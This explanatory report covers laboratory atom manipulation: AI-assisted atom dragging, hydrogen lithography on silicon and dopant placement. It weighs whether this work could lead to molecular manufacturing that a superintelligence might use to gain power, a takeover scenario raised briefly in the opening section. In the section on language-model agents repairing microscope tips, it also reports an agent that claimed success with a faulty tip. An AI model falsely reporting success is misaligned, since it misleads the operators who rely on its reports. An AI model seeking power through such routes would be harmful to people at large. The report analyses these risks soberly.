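# Atom manipulation in the laboratory and the threat of AI-built molecular manufacturing

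## What positional assembly is and why it appears in arguments about AI

Positional assembly means building a structure by putting each part in a chosen place. Most chemistry instead relies on molecules colliding at random, and the chemist picks ingredients and conditions so that enough of the collisions give the right product. Positional assembly with single atoms began in 1990, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM published an image of the company's name spelled out in 35 xenon atoms on nickel. Lutz and Gross (2020) recount in *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms* that this took them 22 hours at a keyboard. More recently, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) described setting nine pairs of carbon atoms into an X-shaped pattern on silicon, with chemical bonds holding each pair in place, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode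 STM*.

Such experiments come up in arguments about AI because they might be a very early step toward a machine that could assemble matter atom by atom and also copy itself. Whoever controlled the first such machine could soon have a great many, without factories, suppliers or workers. Some writers who warn of AI catastrophe, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have proposed that a superintelligence (an AI far better than any person at nearly all intellectual work) could gain power this way, though Yudkowsky's version starts from proteins rather than microscopes. Laboratory results can't settle what a superintelligence could do, but they show what technology it would have to start from.

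### Weak attraction and covalent bonds

A covalent bond forms when two atoms share electrons. It holds them at a definite distance and usually at definite angles, which is why diamond and silicon are stiff. Atoms also attract each other without sharing electrons, because fluctuations in the electron cloud of one induce matching fluctuations in its neighbour. Physicists call this much weaker pull the van der Waals force. Xenon forms bonds with almost nothing, and the van der Waals force holds it in place on cold metal.

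Energies at this scale are measured in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Silvestrelli and Ambrosetti (2015), in *van der Waals-corrected Density Functional Theory simulation of adsorption processes*, cite measurements of about 0.18 to 0.37 eV for the binding of xenon to nickel, compared with 0.5 to 2 eV for typical covalent attachment to a surface. Bonds inside solids and molecules are stronger still. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, give 2.18 to 2.59 eV for a bond between two silicon atoms, and calculate 5.18 eV for the bond between silicon and the pair of carbon atoms that their molecular tool delivers. That last figure is 14 to 29 times the binding energy of xenon on nickel.

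Moving a weakly bound atom sideways across a crystal takes less energy than lifting it off. The atom sits in a shallow dip between the surface atoms below it, and it only has to get over a low ridge to reach the next dip. For xenon on niobium, *First principles studies of a Xe atom adsorbed on Nb(110) surface* (2012) gives a calculated binding energy of 0.284 eV and cites a measured barrier to sliding of about 0.054 eV, roughly a fifth as much. The move leaves the xenon atom chemically unchanged.

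To form a bond, the reacting parts have to meet in the right orientation, and old bonds may have to break. When the instrument pulls back, several bonds share the strain and one of them breaks, but the experimenter does not directly choose which. In the tool that Blue and colleagues used, the carbon pair starts out attached to a germanium atom by a bond with a calculated strength of 5.21 eV. To leave the carbon on the silicon, the germanium bond must break and the silicon bond must hold, yet the calculations make the germanium bond very slightly stronger. Blue and colleagues note that such a small difference makes the product hard to predict.

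The phrase "atom manipulation" does not make this distinction clear. According to *Atomic-scale manipulation and in situ characterization with scanning tunneling microscopy* (2019), it traditionally meant moving weakly held atoms and molecules, and the structures built with a probe have grown from 35 atoms to thousands. That growth is a poor guide to how soon anyone will build a covalent solid of the same size.

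### How the microscopes image and move atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp conducting tip less than a nanometre above a conducting surface and applies a voltage between them. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current rises steeply as the tip approaches the surface, by a factor of 100 for each atomic diameter according to Lutz and Gross. As the tip scans, a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant, and the record of its height forms the image. Because the current is so sensitive to distance, the atom that sticks out furthest from the tip carries most of the current, so even a badly shaped tip can resolve atoms.

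An atomic force microscope (AFM) measures the force between tip and surface instead, so it also works on materials that do not conduct. In most of this research, the tip is mounted on a small vibrating quartz fork, and the force shifts the fork's frequency. The AFM's inventors expected it to measure forces from about 10⁻⁷ newtons, for ionic bonds, down to perhaps 10⁻¹² newtons, for the weakest surface forces, according to *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review of two decades of work, mostly at the University of Nottingham. Many instruments now measure both force and current.

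To move an atom sideways, the operator lowers the tip until it grips the atom, shifts the tip parallel to the surface, and raises it again. Hla's *STM Single Atom/Molecule Manipulation and Its Application to Nanoscience and Technology* distinguishes three modes, in which the tip pulls the atom along behind it by attraction, pushes it ahead by repulsion, or traps it underneath so that the two slide together. In *Lateral manipulation with combined atomic force and scanning tunneling microscopy*, Berwanger, Huber and colleagues (2018) found that moving a metal atom on copper took about 17 to 27 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton) of sideways force. Their iron atoms moved in hops of 255 picometres, the spacing of the copper lattice.

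The tip can also pick an atom up. At normal imaging height, the atom has two resting places, one on the surface and one on the tip, with an energy barrier between them. A voltage can make the resting place on the tip more stable, or the operator can bring the tip so close that the two resting places merge. Electrons from the tip can also break covalent bonds by depositing energy in them.

Mechanosynthesis works without voltage or current. In the clearest demonstration, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues brought a molecule with a reactive carbon end close to a hydrogen atom on silicon (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). They calculated that moving the hydrogen to the carbon lowers the energy by about 2 eV, but that a barrier of about 1.2 eV prevents the transfer at the larger separation they modelled. The barrier shrinks as the gap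 narrows and vanishes at a critical distance, where the hydrogen transfers even near absolute zero. They removed the intended atom in 27 of 28 trials.

Most attempts at this kind of chemistry run into trouble with the tip. Researchers can drag xenon atoms around without knowing exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, but in a chemical reaction those atoms take part in the reaction. Alonso Perez and colleagues write that the usual way to fix a bad tip is to press it into the surface, which changes its structure, and that depositing or extracting an atom can spoil a good tip in the same way. They say this is why researchers slide atoms far more often than they transfer them. Barrera and colleagues got around the problem with an inverted-mode STM, in which molecules of known structure stand on the sample and image a flat silicon probe, and researchers build on the probe.

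### Why the work needs vacuum and cold

The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech Roadmap 2007 WG Proc* (2007), from a nonprofit that promotes molecular nanotechnology, lists three requirements for assembly: a site where the part can bind, a way to deliver the correct part there, and protection of the site from everything else. A vacuum provides the protection. By a rule of thumb in surface physics, at a millionth of a torr, about a billionth of atmospheric pressure, enough gas strikes a surface each second to cover it with one layer of molecules, if they all stick. In ordinary air, this takes about a nanosecond. Barrera and colleagues worked in a system with a base pressure below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ millibar, where it takes more than an hour. Cold also helps, because the chilled metal shields around a microscope trap stray gas. Hla reports pressures inside them well below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ torr, where it takes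 seven hours or more.

The other reason for cold is that warm atoms wander. The rate at which an atom hops over a barrier of height *E* at temperature *T* is roughly

rate ≈ 10¹² per second × exp(−*E* / *k*T),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and 10¹² is a typical number of attempts per second. Berwanger and colleagues cite a barrier of 0.0285 eV for iron on copper and worked at 7 kelvin, where an atom's average thermal energy is 0.0009 eV. Put into the formula, those numbers give about one spontaneous hop in ten years. At 77 kelvin the same atom would hop some ten billion times a second.

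Experiments in this field are therefore often run at about 4 kelvin, the boiling point of helium, or 77 kelvin, the boiling point of nitrogen. Weakly held atoms generally require the lower temperature. Covalent structures remain stable at much higher temperatures, and the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter from a review of the US nanotechnology programme, notes that patterns made by removing hydrogen from silicon survive at room temperature and above. Experimenters still often build covalent structures at 4 kelvin, partly to keep the microscope stable, because a tip that drifts by an atom's width between the image and the approach will hit the wrong target. Eigler's microscope limited uncontrolled motion to 2 picometres, a hundredth of an atom's diameter.

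### From a single operation to a weapon

In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which factories would have molecule-sized machinery. Tiny arms and conveyors would move reactive molecular fragments into position and press them together to form bonds. Enormous numbers of these devices working in parallel would make large, atomically precise products, including more factories. The National Research Council compares such systems to highly miniaturised scanning probes, or to engineered versions of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine. It says that to make large objects they would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Drexler has offered technical arguments that all of this is achievable, which the chemist Richard Smalley disputed.

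For molecular manufacturing to become a threat, a chain of claims has to hold:

1. Single operations work: an instrument can add or remove a chosen atom at a chosen site.
2. Long sequences of operations work, reliably enough to finish something large.
3. The products include working parts, such as bearings, arms and motors.
4. The parts make up a machine that can build a complete copy of itself.
5. The machine, or something it makes, can do harm in the world outside the laboratory.

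Each link adds a new difficulty, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If every step in a longer job had the success rate of 27 in 28 seen in the trials, and nobody could repair a failure, the chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake would be a little under half, and of completing a hundred, less than 3%. Even a long sequence that succeeds may leave only a flat pattern on a surface, whereas a bearing has to detach from the surface and turn.

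Self-replication would be a much bigger step. Everything probes have built so far was made with a table-sized instrument, with people preparing the tips, samples and vacuum. A self-replicating machine would have to contain an equivalent of all this and be able to make every part of it. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe Drexler's nanofactory as the most ambitious version of their own research programme. They say that anything even remotely like it would need much more than manipulation protocols, including automated decision-making at every stage, from recognising what is in the image to choosing the next move. Even a machine that could copy itself would be unable to spread outside the laboratory if it worked only at 4 kelvin, in vacuum, from purified ingredients.

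The same caution applies if probes turn out to be a dead end. That would be evidence against building the machine with probes, but it would leave open a route through proteins or DNA, which already work in warm water and in huge numbers.

### What to measure

Six measures make the laboratory results comparable: rate, yield, range of reactions, longest sequence, operating conditions, and whether anyone can see and repair errors.

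Rate is the number of operations in a given time. Eigler and Schweizer averaged about 38 minutes per xenon atom. Much of the time in atom manipulation goes to imaging. Cowie and colleagues, for example, lower the probe in steps of 50 picometres and take a new image after every step.

Yield is the share of attempts at one operation that give the intended product. Barrera and colleagues' yield was 27 out of 28, or 96%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 99%. They generally repeated the approach, going deeper each time, until something changed, and then scored the result. Their figure is therefore the chance that the change was the right one, not the chance that a single approach works.

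The range of reactions is the variety of atoms and fragments that a method can add or remove. A method can work very well and still have a narrow range. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe a technique, developed by Sugimoto and co-workers, that places silicon atoms in a layer of tin by swapping atoms one at a time between the tip and the layer, and restores the tip after each swap. It depends on a lucky match between tin and silicon that does not readily carry over to other materials.

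Counting operations to find the longest sequence can mislead, because only some operations depend on earlier ones. If one of nine separate carbon pairs fails, it spoils only one spot. But adding a second pair on top of the first, to make a chain of four carbons, works only if the first is in place and correctly bonded. Cowie and colleagues did both, with a yield of 93% for a first pair on silicon and 84% (27 of 32) for the final step of a structure that took four transfers.

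Operating conditions cover the temperature and pressure during assembly and, separately, those the product can survive. The carbon pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, which is encouraging but does not show whether they would last at room temperature.

Error repair may matter most of all for long sequences, since without it every mistake is permanent. Some repairs are already possible. Two groups have put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon sites that had lost them, which the Nottingham researchers had tried and failed to do, and Blue and colleagues removed stray silicon atoms that one of their reactions had left behind. Each repair fixes one kind of mistake, and only if the operator has noticed it. Noticing mistakes is harder than the images suggest. In one AFM experiment that Alonso Perez and colleagues recount, bright lines appeared between molecules joined by hydrogen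 bonds (a weak kind of link), but equally bright lines appeared where two nitrogen atoms sat close together with no bond. Such lines appear because the flexible molecule at the end of the tip bends.

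## Moving atoms on metal surfaces, by hand and by learning software

Don Eigler first moved a single atom on purpose in September 1989, and about six weeks later he and Erhard Schweizer finished their 35-atom logo. This kind of work has since become much faster, almost entirely because software now does most of the operator's job. The physical operation, sliding something along a flat, cold surface, has changed much less.

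### Dragging xenon by hand

Working at 4 kelvin, Eigler and Schweizer lowered a tungsten tip to each xenon atom, dragged the atom into place and lifted the tip away. The result depends on the tip's height. Buldum, Ciraci and Erkoc (1995), in *Lateral translation of an Xe atom on metal surfaces*, simulated a tungsten tip passing over xenon on nickel. With the tip more than 0.56 nanometres above the surface, the atom stayed where it was. At 0.54 nanometres it jumped onto the tip, and below 0.50 nanometres it stayed on the surface and followed the tip, hopping from one hollow to the next. When the tip travelled at right angles to that direction, lowering it by about 0.01 nanometres made it push the atom instead of pulling it. These figures are only a guide, because the simulation held the atoms of the tip and the surface rigid. When Buldum and colleagues let those atoms move, the tip pushed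 the xenon at a height where the rigid tip had pulled it.

Such a narrow margin is tolerable here because mistakes are easy to correct. A xenon atom that slips away from the tip settles in a nearby hollow, and the operator can go back for it.

### Automating the routine

*Autonomous Atom Assembly* (Celotta, Stroscio and colleagues, 2003) reports that people at the time still moved atoms by hand or with only rudimentary help from a computer. The group, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out to automate the whole process. NIST's *Atom Manipulation with the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* describes the system. The researchers scatter atoms thinly on clean copper and give the program a diagram of the structure they want. The program images the surface, locates each atom on the copper lattice, and plans tip moves that will bring atoms to the marked positions as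 quickly as possible. The microscope carries out the plan, which allows for correcting errors, and then images the finished structure.

The group tested this with cobalt at 2.3 to 4.3 kelvin. NIST's *Autonomous Atom Assembly of Nanostructures using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope* shows the institute's logo, which the system assembled perfectly in four steps. It reports that the system also built lattices of carbon monoxide molecules. Stroscio, Celotta and colleagues (2014) wrote that the human effort each atom required had limited the technique, and that path planning produced precise structures in less time.

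The NIST researchers also found that an atom's hops can be detected in the tunnelling current. When they trapped a cobalt atom under a stationary tip, the current jumped between two levels as the atom switched between neighbouring hollows. Later systems used such signals to skip some of the imaging.

Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, applied the NIST method on a much larger scale. They coated a copper crystal with a single layer of chlorine atoms and moved the gaps in that layer, called vacancies. To move a vacancy, they passed a current of about a microampere through a point between it and a neighbouring chlorine atom, which then hopped into the gap. Each bit consisted of one chlorine atom and one vacancy, and their order determined whether it was 0 or 1. Including the spacing between bits, each bit took up six lattice sites, so the 8,128 bits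 covered nearly 49,000 sites.

The program built a block of 64 bits in about ten minutes and could rewrite one in two minutes. At ten minutes each, the 127 working blocks would take about 21 hours to build, nearly the same time that Eigler and Schweizer needed for 35 atoms. With a good tip, more than 99% of the vacancies that moved went in the intended direction. That figure excludes tries in which nothing moved, and one move could take several tries. After each try, the program compared the tip's height over the old and new positions to see whether the move had worked. If a vacancy had gone the wrong way, the program made a new plan.

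The chlorine layer explains much of this reliability. It forms a grid that the microscope can image, and every vacancy sits at one of the grid's sites. The layer also holds vacancies in place at higher temperatures. Kalff and colleagues built the memory at 1.5 kelvin and found that the vacancies they had arranged stayed in place for at least 44 hours at 77.5 kelvin, unless they were within two lattice cells of each other.

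The system could only rearrange the vacancies it started with. The researchers had no controlled way to create or fill a vacancy without altering the tip, so they had to set the number when they prepared the sample. The program moved spare vacancies aside for use in later blocks. Defects and contamination made 17 of the 144 blocks unusable.

### Software that learns by trial and error

A program with fixed settings works well until the tip changes. Chen, Aapro and colleagues (2022), in *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, tried to move silver atoms on silver using the same voltage, conductance (which sets how close the tip comes) and tip path under three different tip conditions. The success rates were 100%, 92% and 68%.

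Reinforcement learning is one way to cope with such changes. The software tries an action, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts its choices to raise its future scores. The researchers define success, and the software learns how to achieve it. The method suits a task in which nobody can see the atoms at the end of the tip, but it usually takes a great many attempts.

Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, were the first to use reinforcement learning to automate a task at the scale of single molecules. They worked at 5 kelvin with PTCDA, a flat molecule of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen that forms a dense layer on silver. The software had to lift single molecules out of the layer. An oxygen atom at one end of each molecule bonds to the microscope's tip, but hydrogen bonds hold the molecule to its neighbours. If the tip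 moves along most paths, its bond to the molecule breaks before the molecule comes free, so the tip has to peel the molecule out along its length.

At each step, the software raised the tip by 0.01 nanometres, either straight up or with a sideways shift of 0.03 nanometres in one of four directions. It received a small reward for each step, a large one for freeing the molecule and a penalty for losing it. After a failure, the molecule dropped back into its place in the layer and the software could try again.

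In a simulation, a standard learning method typically needed more than 150 attempts, and a real microscope's tip would probably have changed before then. Leinen and colleagues sped up learning in two ways. Between attempts, their software practised on a simple model of where the bond had already broken, and it gave extra weight to the risk of breakage so that it kept well clear of those places. It then learned fast enough to use on the microscope, where removing a molecule took 5 to 10 minutes, partly because the researchers had slowed the process to watch it. Their image shows a layer with 16 molecules missing.

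The number of attempts needed to remove a molecule depended heavily on the tip, and with the weakest tips the software never succeeded. The tip changed during 20% of the removal experiments, and the researchers left those experiments out of their statistics. The results therefore show that software can find a workable path, but they overstate how often an unattended run would succeed. A person also checked each removal by putting the molecule down elsewhere and imaging the gap it had left.

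Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train software to move single silver atoms at about 5 kelvin. In each episode, the software had up to five moves to bring an atom to a random target between 0.288 and 2 nanometres away. It chose the voltage, the conductance, and where the tip started and stopped. Training took about 2,000 episodes, or 6,000 moves. Each move and its scan took roughly a minute, so training used about 100 hours of microscope time. In its best 100 episodes, the software succeeded every time, with an average error of 0.089 nanometres. After the tip changed, the software's performance fell and then recovered, usually within a few hundred more episodes.

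Hollows of the same kind on this surface are 0.288 nanometres apart, so a random target can be up to 0.166 nanometres from the nearest one. Chen and colleagues counted any smaller error as a success, but the surface has two kinds of hollow, and an atom in the wrong one can still fall within that limit. They estimated that the atom reached the hollow nearest the target 93% of the time if it could rest in only one kind, and 61% if it could rest equally well in both. Their record of the atoms' movements shows atoms resting in both kinds, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

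The trained software then built a pattern of 42 atoms in 66 moves. This took about an hour, not counting the time spent putting the atoms on the surface or training the software. Path-planning programs assigned each atom a destination and split long paths into short ones that avoided collisions.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) combined most of these methods in one system that moves carbon monoxide molecules on copper at 9.7 kelvin. An image-recognition network finds the molecules, an assignment program matches them to targets, and reinforcement learning sets the voltage, current and speed. They first trained the software on a stored set of mostly random moves, which takes less microscope time than learning from scratch. They also moved the tip along the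 rows of copper atoms, where molecules slide most easily.

The system arranged 37 molecules into a lattice that makes the copper's surface electrons behave like those in graphene, a single sheet of carbon atoms. Measurements of the finished lattice showed the expected dip in conductance, so the structure worked as a whole. But the placement was less strict than in the silver experiments. In a smaller test structure, Narasimha and colleagues accepted errors of up to 0.3 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring copper atoms. They also had to retrain the software for a new tip. When the tip deteriorated during construction, sometimes so badly that molecules moved the wrong way, a person stopped the run and repaired the tip. They therefore call the system semi-automated, and say that full autonomy needs a robust way to recondition the tip.

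In July 2026, language models did that job. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) connected the models to an STM at 4.5 kelvin through software that let the models read the instrument, change its settings and see the resulting images. A person first taught the system the standard techniques, such as pressing the tip repeatedly into the surface or applying a voltage pulse, and how to tell a bad tip from a dirty surface. The researchers then deliberately spoiled a tip and left the system to repair it.

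OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished in 70.8 minutes without further help. It used a gentler version of the pressing technique than it had been taught, and twice changed its plan after unexpected images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 repaired a different tip in 116 minutes, although the motor that moves the tip to new areas had jammed, a fault mentioned in its instructions. A human expert confirmed both results. GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model, received the same instructions as Claude Opus 5 and failed.

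Tip repair is hard to script because the same action can have opposite effects. During the Claude run, a 5-volt, one-millisecond pulse made the tip worse, and the next, identical pulse sharpened it. The system has to check each result before choosing the next action.

The models handled undisclosed faults less well. When Cheng and colleagues secretly loaded a bent tip, the agent first reported success, which the operator rejected. It later detected a problem and stopped, but never identified the fault. The human operator then took over and could not fix the tip either. In another run, the agent worked for 222 minutes, found dirt everywhere it could reach and suggested replacing the tip. A person then turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software could not do. After that, the agent finished in 29 minutes; the tip had probably been nearly good enough all along.

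Two unattended successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents only prepared tips and moved no atoms. But they handled the problem that had stopped the carbon monoxide system. Combining the agents with that system could probably let it run much longer without a person, at least for structures on clean metal.

Language models may not be the best choice for the moves themselves. In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can be unreliable at numerical and spatial tasks, and that ordinary algorithms do such work more efficiently and reproducibly. In their AFM system, a language model decides what kind of measurement would help answer a scientific question, and algorithms choose the exact coordinates and enforce the safety limits. In a test that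 involved only measurement and moved no atoms, the system followed a one-sentence instruction to measure 13 places on a ceramic, and concluded that its images could not distinguish between two possible explanations.

Software has also begun to control chemical reactions. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites work in which deep learning drives reactions at chosen individual bonds in porphyrins (flat, ring-shaped molecules) on gold. Each porphyrin carries four bromine atoms, so chemists had built in the reactive sites beforehand.

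### Which parts of the work software speeds up

Software has clearly improved three parts of the work: choosing paths, adapting to a changed tip, and working for hours without an operator. It is also beginning to improve tip repair, which can take an expert hours.

Scanning is still slow. In the silver experiments, a move and its scan took about a minute, most of it spent scanning. Chen and colleagues trained a network to detect from the current whether the atom had moved, so they could skip unnecessary scans, but they still scanned after about 90% of moves during training. Better software could lower that share, but a much faster scan requires different hardware. Kalff and colleagues, whose system read about one bit per second, suggested that high-frequency electronics already demonstrated by others could read their memory at about a million bits per second. These electronics would speed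 up reading, but the microscope would still have to move each vacancy separately.

Preparing samples is also still manual and slow. Chen and colleagues cleaned their silver crystal by repeatedly bombarding it with neon ions and heating it. Making the chlorine layer required exposing a hot copper crystal to copper chloride vapour for a carefully timed period, because the length of exposure determined the number of vacancies. No choice of tip path can make up for a bad surface, as the 222-minute run showed. A motorised sample holder would have solved that problem, and Cheng and colleagues recommend adding sensors and actuators for jobs that only a person can do now. These additions are ordinary engineering and would bring the whole process closer to running unattended.

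The available chemistry has changed least. Learning software searches among the voltages, currents, speeds and paths that the researchers allow, and it can find only reactions that the atoms, the surface and the tip make possible. Chen and colleagues trained it on cobalt as well as silver, and they expect it to find workable settings for new combinations of atom and surface. Whether AI could design better reactions is part of the wider estimate of how much it could speed up the field.

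### Why these success rates do not carry over to covalent construction

Sliding an atom allows retries. If one try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of success within five is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

A method that works half the time would therefore succeed in 97% of episodes that allow five moves. Chen and colleagues' 100% is a success rate per episode, which makes it a weaker measure of how often a single move works. The same is true of the vacancies that needed several tries. In covalent construction, a part that bonds in the wrong way usually stays there and may block the site. When Cowie and colleagues added a second carbon pair to the first, they could not simply pick up a badly bonded pair and try again, as they could have with a silver atom.

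The surface also corrects small errors in sliding. The tip only has to bring a silver atom close to a hollow, and the atom settles into it. This works even for atoms that bind to the surface much more strongly than xenon, because they form much the same bond in each hollow. Diamond doesn't correct errors this way when a carbon atom is added to it. If the carbon atom arrives in the wrong orientation, it may form a different bond, or none.

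Training would be harder too. The 6,000 practice moves used the same few silver atoms over and over, and Leinen and colleagues' molecule fell back into place after each failure. A molecular tool is used up once it gives up its carbon pair. To practise a carbon transfer 6,000 times, researchers would need 6,000 loaded tools, a supply of fresh build sites and a way to recognise the product each time. Software that learned from far fewer trials, or from accurate simulations, would ease this problem, but Leinen and colleagues found that atomic simulations were either too imprecise or required too much computation to train on.

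Finally, sliding only rearranges atoms already on the surface. To build a solid, an instrument has to add and remove atoms layer by layer and stay usable throughout. Kalff and colleagues could not add or remove even a chlorine atom in a controlled way without altering the tip, and their memory worked because it required neither step. Only the parts of their system that recognise sites, plan the order of work and check each result carry over to building a solid. Groups that pattern silicon, where the tip has to break a covalent bond at every site, have written similar software.

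## Removing hydrogen from silicon and placing single dopant atoms

Eigler and Schweizer's xenon letters lasted only as long as the nickel stayed cold. Joseph Lyding and colleagues at the University of Illinois were inspired by the letters but wanted patterns that would survive at room temperature on silicon, the material of ordinary electronics. In 1994 they published a method for making such patterns by coating a silicon crystal with hydrogen, then using the tip of an STM to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. Other groups adapted this method to place single atoms inside the crystal. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results in chapters by the groups that do the work.

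### From clean crystal to buried atom

On the silicon surface that these groups use, the top atoms sit in pairs, and the pairs line up in rows 0.77 nanometres apart. Each atom in a pair has one bond to spare. Hydrogen lithography makes use of that bond in five steps:

1. Researchers clean the crystal by heating it to about 1,200 °C in vacuum, then let in hydrogen gas. A hot tungsten filament splits the gas into single atoms, and one of these caps each spare bond.
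2. The STM tip removes hydrogen at chosen places and leaves dangling bonds there. The rest of the hydrogen serves as a mask.
3. Researchers let in phosphine, a gas whose molecules consist of one phosphorus and three hydrogen atoms. It sticks to patches of dangling bonds but not to the mask.
4. They heat the crystal to about 350 °C. Phosphorus atoms that have lost their hydrogen take the place of silicon atoms in the top layer.
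5. They grow fresh silicon over the phosphorus. The crystal has to stay cool enough that the phosphorus does not move, and at such temperatures good crystal grows only at about one atomic layer a minute. A cap 10 nanometres thick therefore takes more than an hour.

The crystal can then leave the vacuum chamber. Researchers use marks they etched beforehand to find the buried device, then add metal contacts. The finished device can last for years.

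Phosphorus is a dopant, an impurity that changes how silicon conducts electricity. Chipmakers normally scatter dopants at random. The demand for exact placement came mainly from the physicist Bruce Kane's 1998 proposal to build a quantum computer from regularly spaced phosphorus atoms in silicon. Nobody could make such an array at the time. In 2003 Schofield and colleagues placed a single phosphorus atom with an accuracy of about a nanometre.

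### How electrons remove hydrogen, and how fast

The tip can work in two modes, and in the precise one the voltage stays below 6 volts, according to *Model-based Control of the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2023). Successive electrons make the bond between silicon and hydrogen vibrate harder until the hydrogen leaves, which works because the vibration lasts unusually long. A single electron at the usual settings rarely breaks the bond. Chlorine can also serve as a mask, but its bond to silicon has no such long-lived vibration, and the tip removes chlorine atoms less precisely.

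The process uses electrons very inefficiently. At Lyding's typical settings of 3 volts, 10 nanoamperes and a tip speed of 10 nanometres per second, it takes about six billion electrons to draw each nanometre of line. At higher voltages each electron can break a bond by itself, which is faster, but the electrons spread out on their way to the surface. *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024) reports that the resulting lines are 4 to 5 nanometres wide with rough edges.

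In the roadmap, James Owen of the Texas company Zyvex Labs and two co-authors give speeds of about 100 atoms per second for the precise mode and about 1,000 for the coarse one. A square micrometre of this surface holds nearly seven million hydrogen atoms, so removing them all would take about 19 hours in the precise mode and about two in the coarse one. Lyding has kept atomic resolution while moving the tip at 1,000 nanometres per second by using far more current. Owen and his co-authors warn that standard control circuits probably can't keep the tip from crashing into the surface at such speeds, because the gap between them is less than a nanometre.

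Lyding also compares the method with the extreme ultraviolet light used to print the most advanced chips. He estimates that the light draws lines eleven orders of magnitude faster than his fast-moving tip, though his stated assumptions give twelve.

### Hitting the right atom and repairing mistakes

*Robust incorporation in multi-donor patches created using atomic-precision advanced manufacturing* (2022) reports the average results of 36 attempts to clear hydrogen from a window 3 nanometres square. The tip often cleared too many sites and, less often, too few. The paper's model predicts that many of these errors do no harm when the window is meant to hold several phosphorus atoms, possibly because phosphine does not stick to a lone dangling bond. Such errors are much more likely to harm a device that depends on single atoms.

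In *Lithography for robust and editable atomic-scale silicon devices and memories*, Achal, Rashidi and colleagues (2018) aimed to make patterns without errors. At 4.5 kelvin, a program located every hydrogen atom from one image of the surface. It then moved the tip to each target and applied 20-millisecond pulses, starting at 1.8 volts and rising to 3 if necessary. A jump in the current showed that the hydrogen had left, so the program moved on without taking another image. It wrongly registered a removal in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

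Aiming was a bigger problem. Before the microscope reached a steady temperature, accuracy for one pattern was about 35%. Accuracy rose above 85% when the program paused periodically to compare the surface with a reference image and correct for drift.

The group fixed the remaining errors by putting hydrogen back. *Passivation of dangling bonds on hydrogenated Si(100)-2×1* (2017) had demonstrated this by touching a dangling bond with a tip that carried a hydrogen atom. An earlier procedure with an AFM took about 10 seconds per site, but Achal and colleagues did it with an STM in about one second. They placed the tip over the dangling bond, lowered it by about half a nanometre and watched for the sudden change in current that showed the hydrogen had transferred. They recorded 119 successful transfers with seven different tips, and about 90% of these happened before the tip had moved 0.55 nanometres.

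A tip could repair three sites on average, and five at most, before it ran out of hydrogen. It then had to move to an unused area and collect more by making new dangling bonds. A person still had to identify the errors. *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) describes a way to avoid the supply problem by using the tip to prepare sites where hydrogen molecules from the surrounding gas react.

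By combining removal and repair, Achal and colleagues made a pattern of 62 dangling bonds in 250 seconds, the largest error-free pattern at that time. This rate, one site every four seconds, is some 400 times slower than writing lines at 100 atoms per second. The pattern stored 192 bits, which encoded a tune from a video game. The team calculates that a dangling bond at room temperature would move by chance about once in 500 years. These patterns clearly meet Lyding's aim of surviving warming, though they still need a vacuum or a protective seal.

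### Why the gas limits precision

Even with a perfect mask, a dopant may not end up exactly where intended. The tip determines where phosphine can stick, but the molecules arrive at random times and in random orientations, and the operator does not control the reactions that follow.

The standard patch for one phosphorus atom is three silicon pairs in a row, with all six hydrogens removed. Up to three phosphine molecules can land there, and each loses a hydrogen atom to a neighbouring dangling bond. On heating, one of the three should pass its two remaining hydrogens to the others, which turn back into phosphine and leave behind a single bare phosphorus atom. But the molecules do not always settle in the right arrangement. In *Enhanced Atomic Precision Fabrication by Adsorption of Phosphine into Engineered Dangling Bonds*, Wyrick, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined 27 of these patches, all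 with perfect masks, and identified a dozen different arrangements.

The best estimate is that the standard method puts a phosphorus atom into the crystal 63% of the time, give or take 10 points. Wyrick and colleagues got 53% in their trials, leaving out two patches where heating changed nothing. At 63% per site, a device that needed ten single phosphorus atoms would come out right about once in a hundred tries.

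Researchers have mostly designed around this. In 2012 Martin Fuechsle and colleagues in Sydney built a transistor whose working part was a single phosphorus atom, with phosphorus-doped wires leading to it in the same layer of the crystal. Wyrick and colleagues counted only two such transistors by 2021. The makers of one used a patch big enough for several atoms and learned afterwards, from electrical measurements, that it held exactly one.

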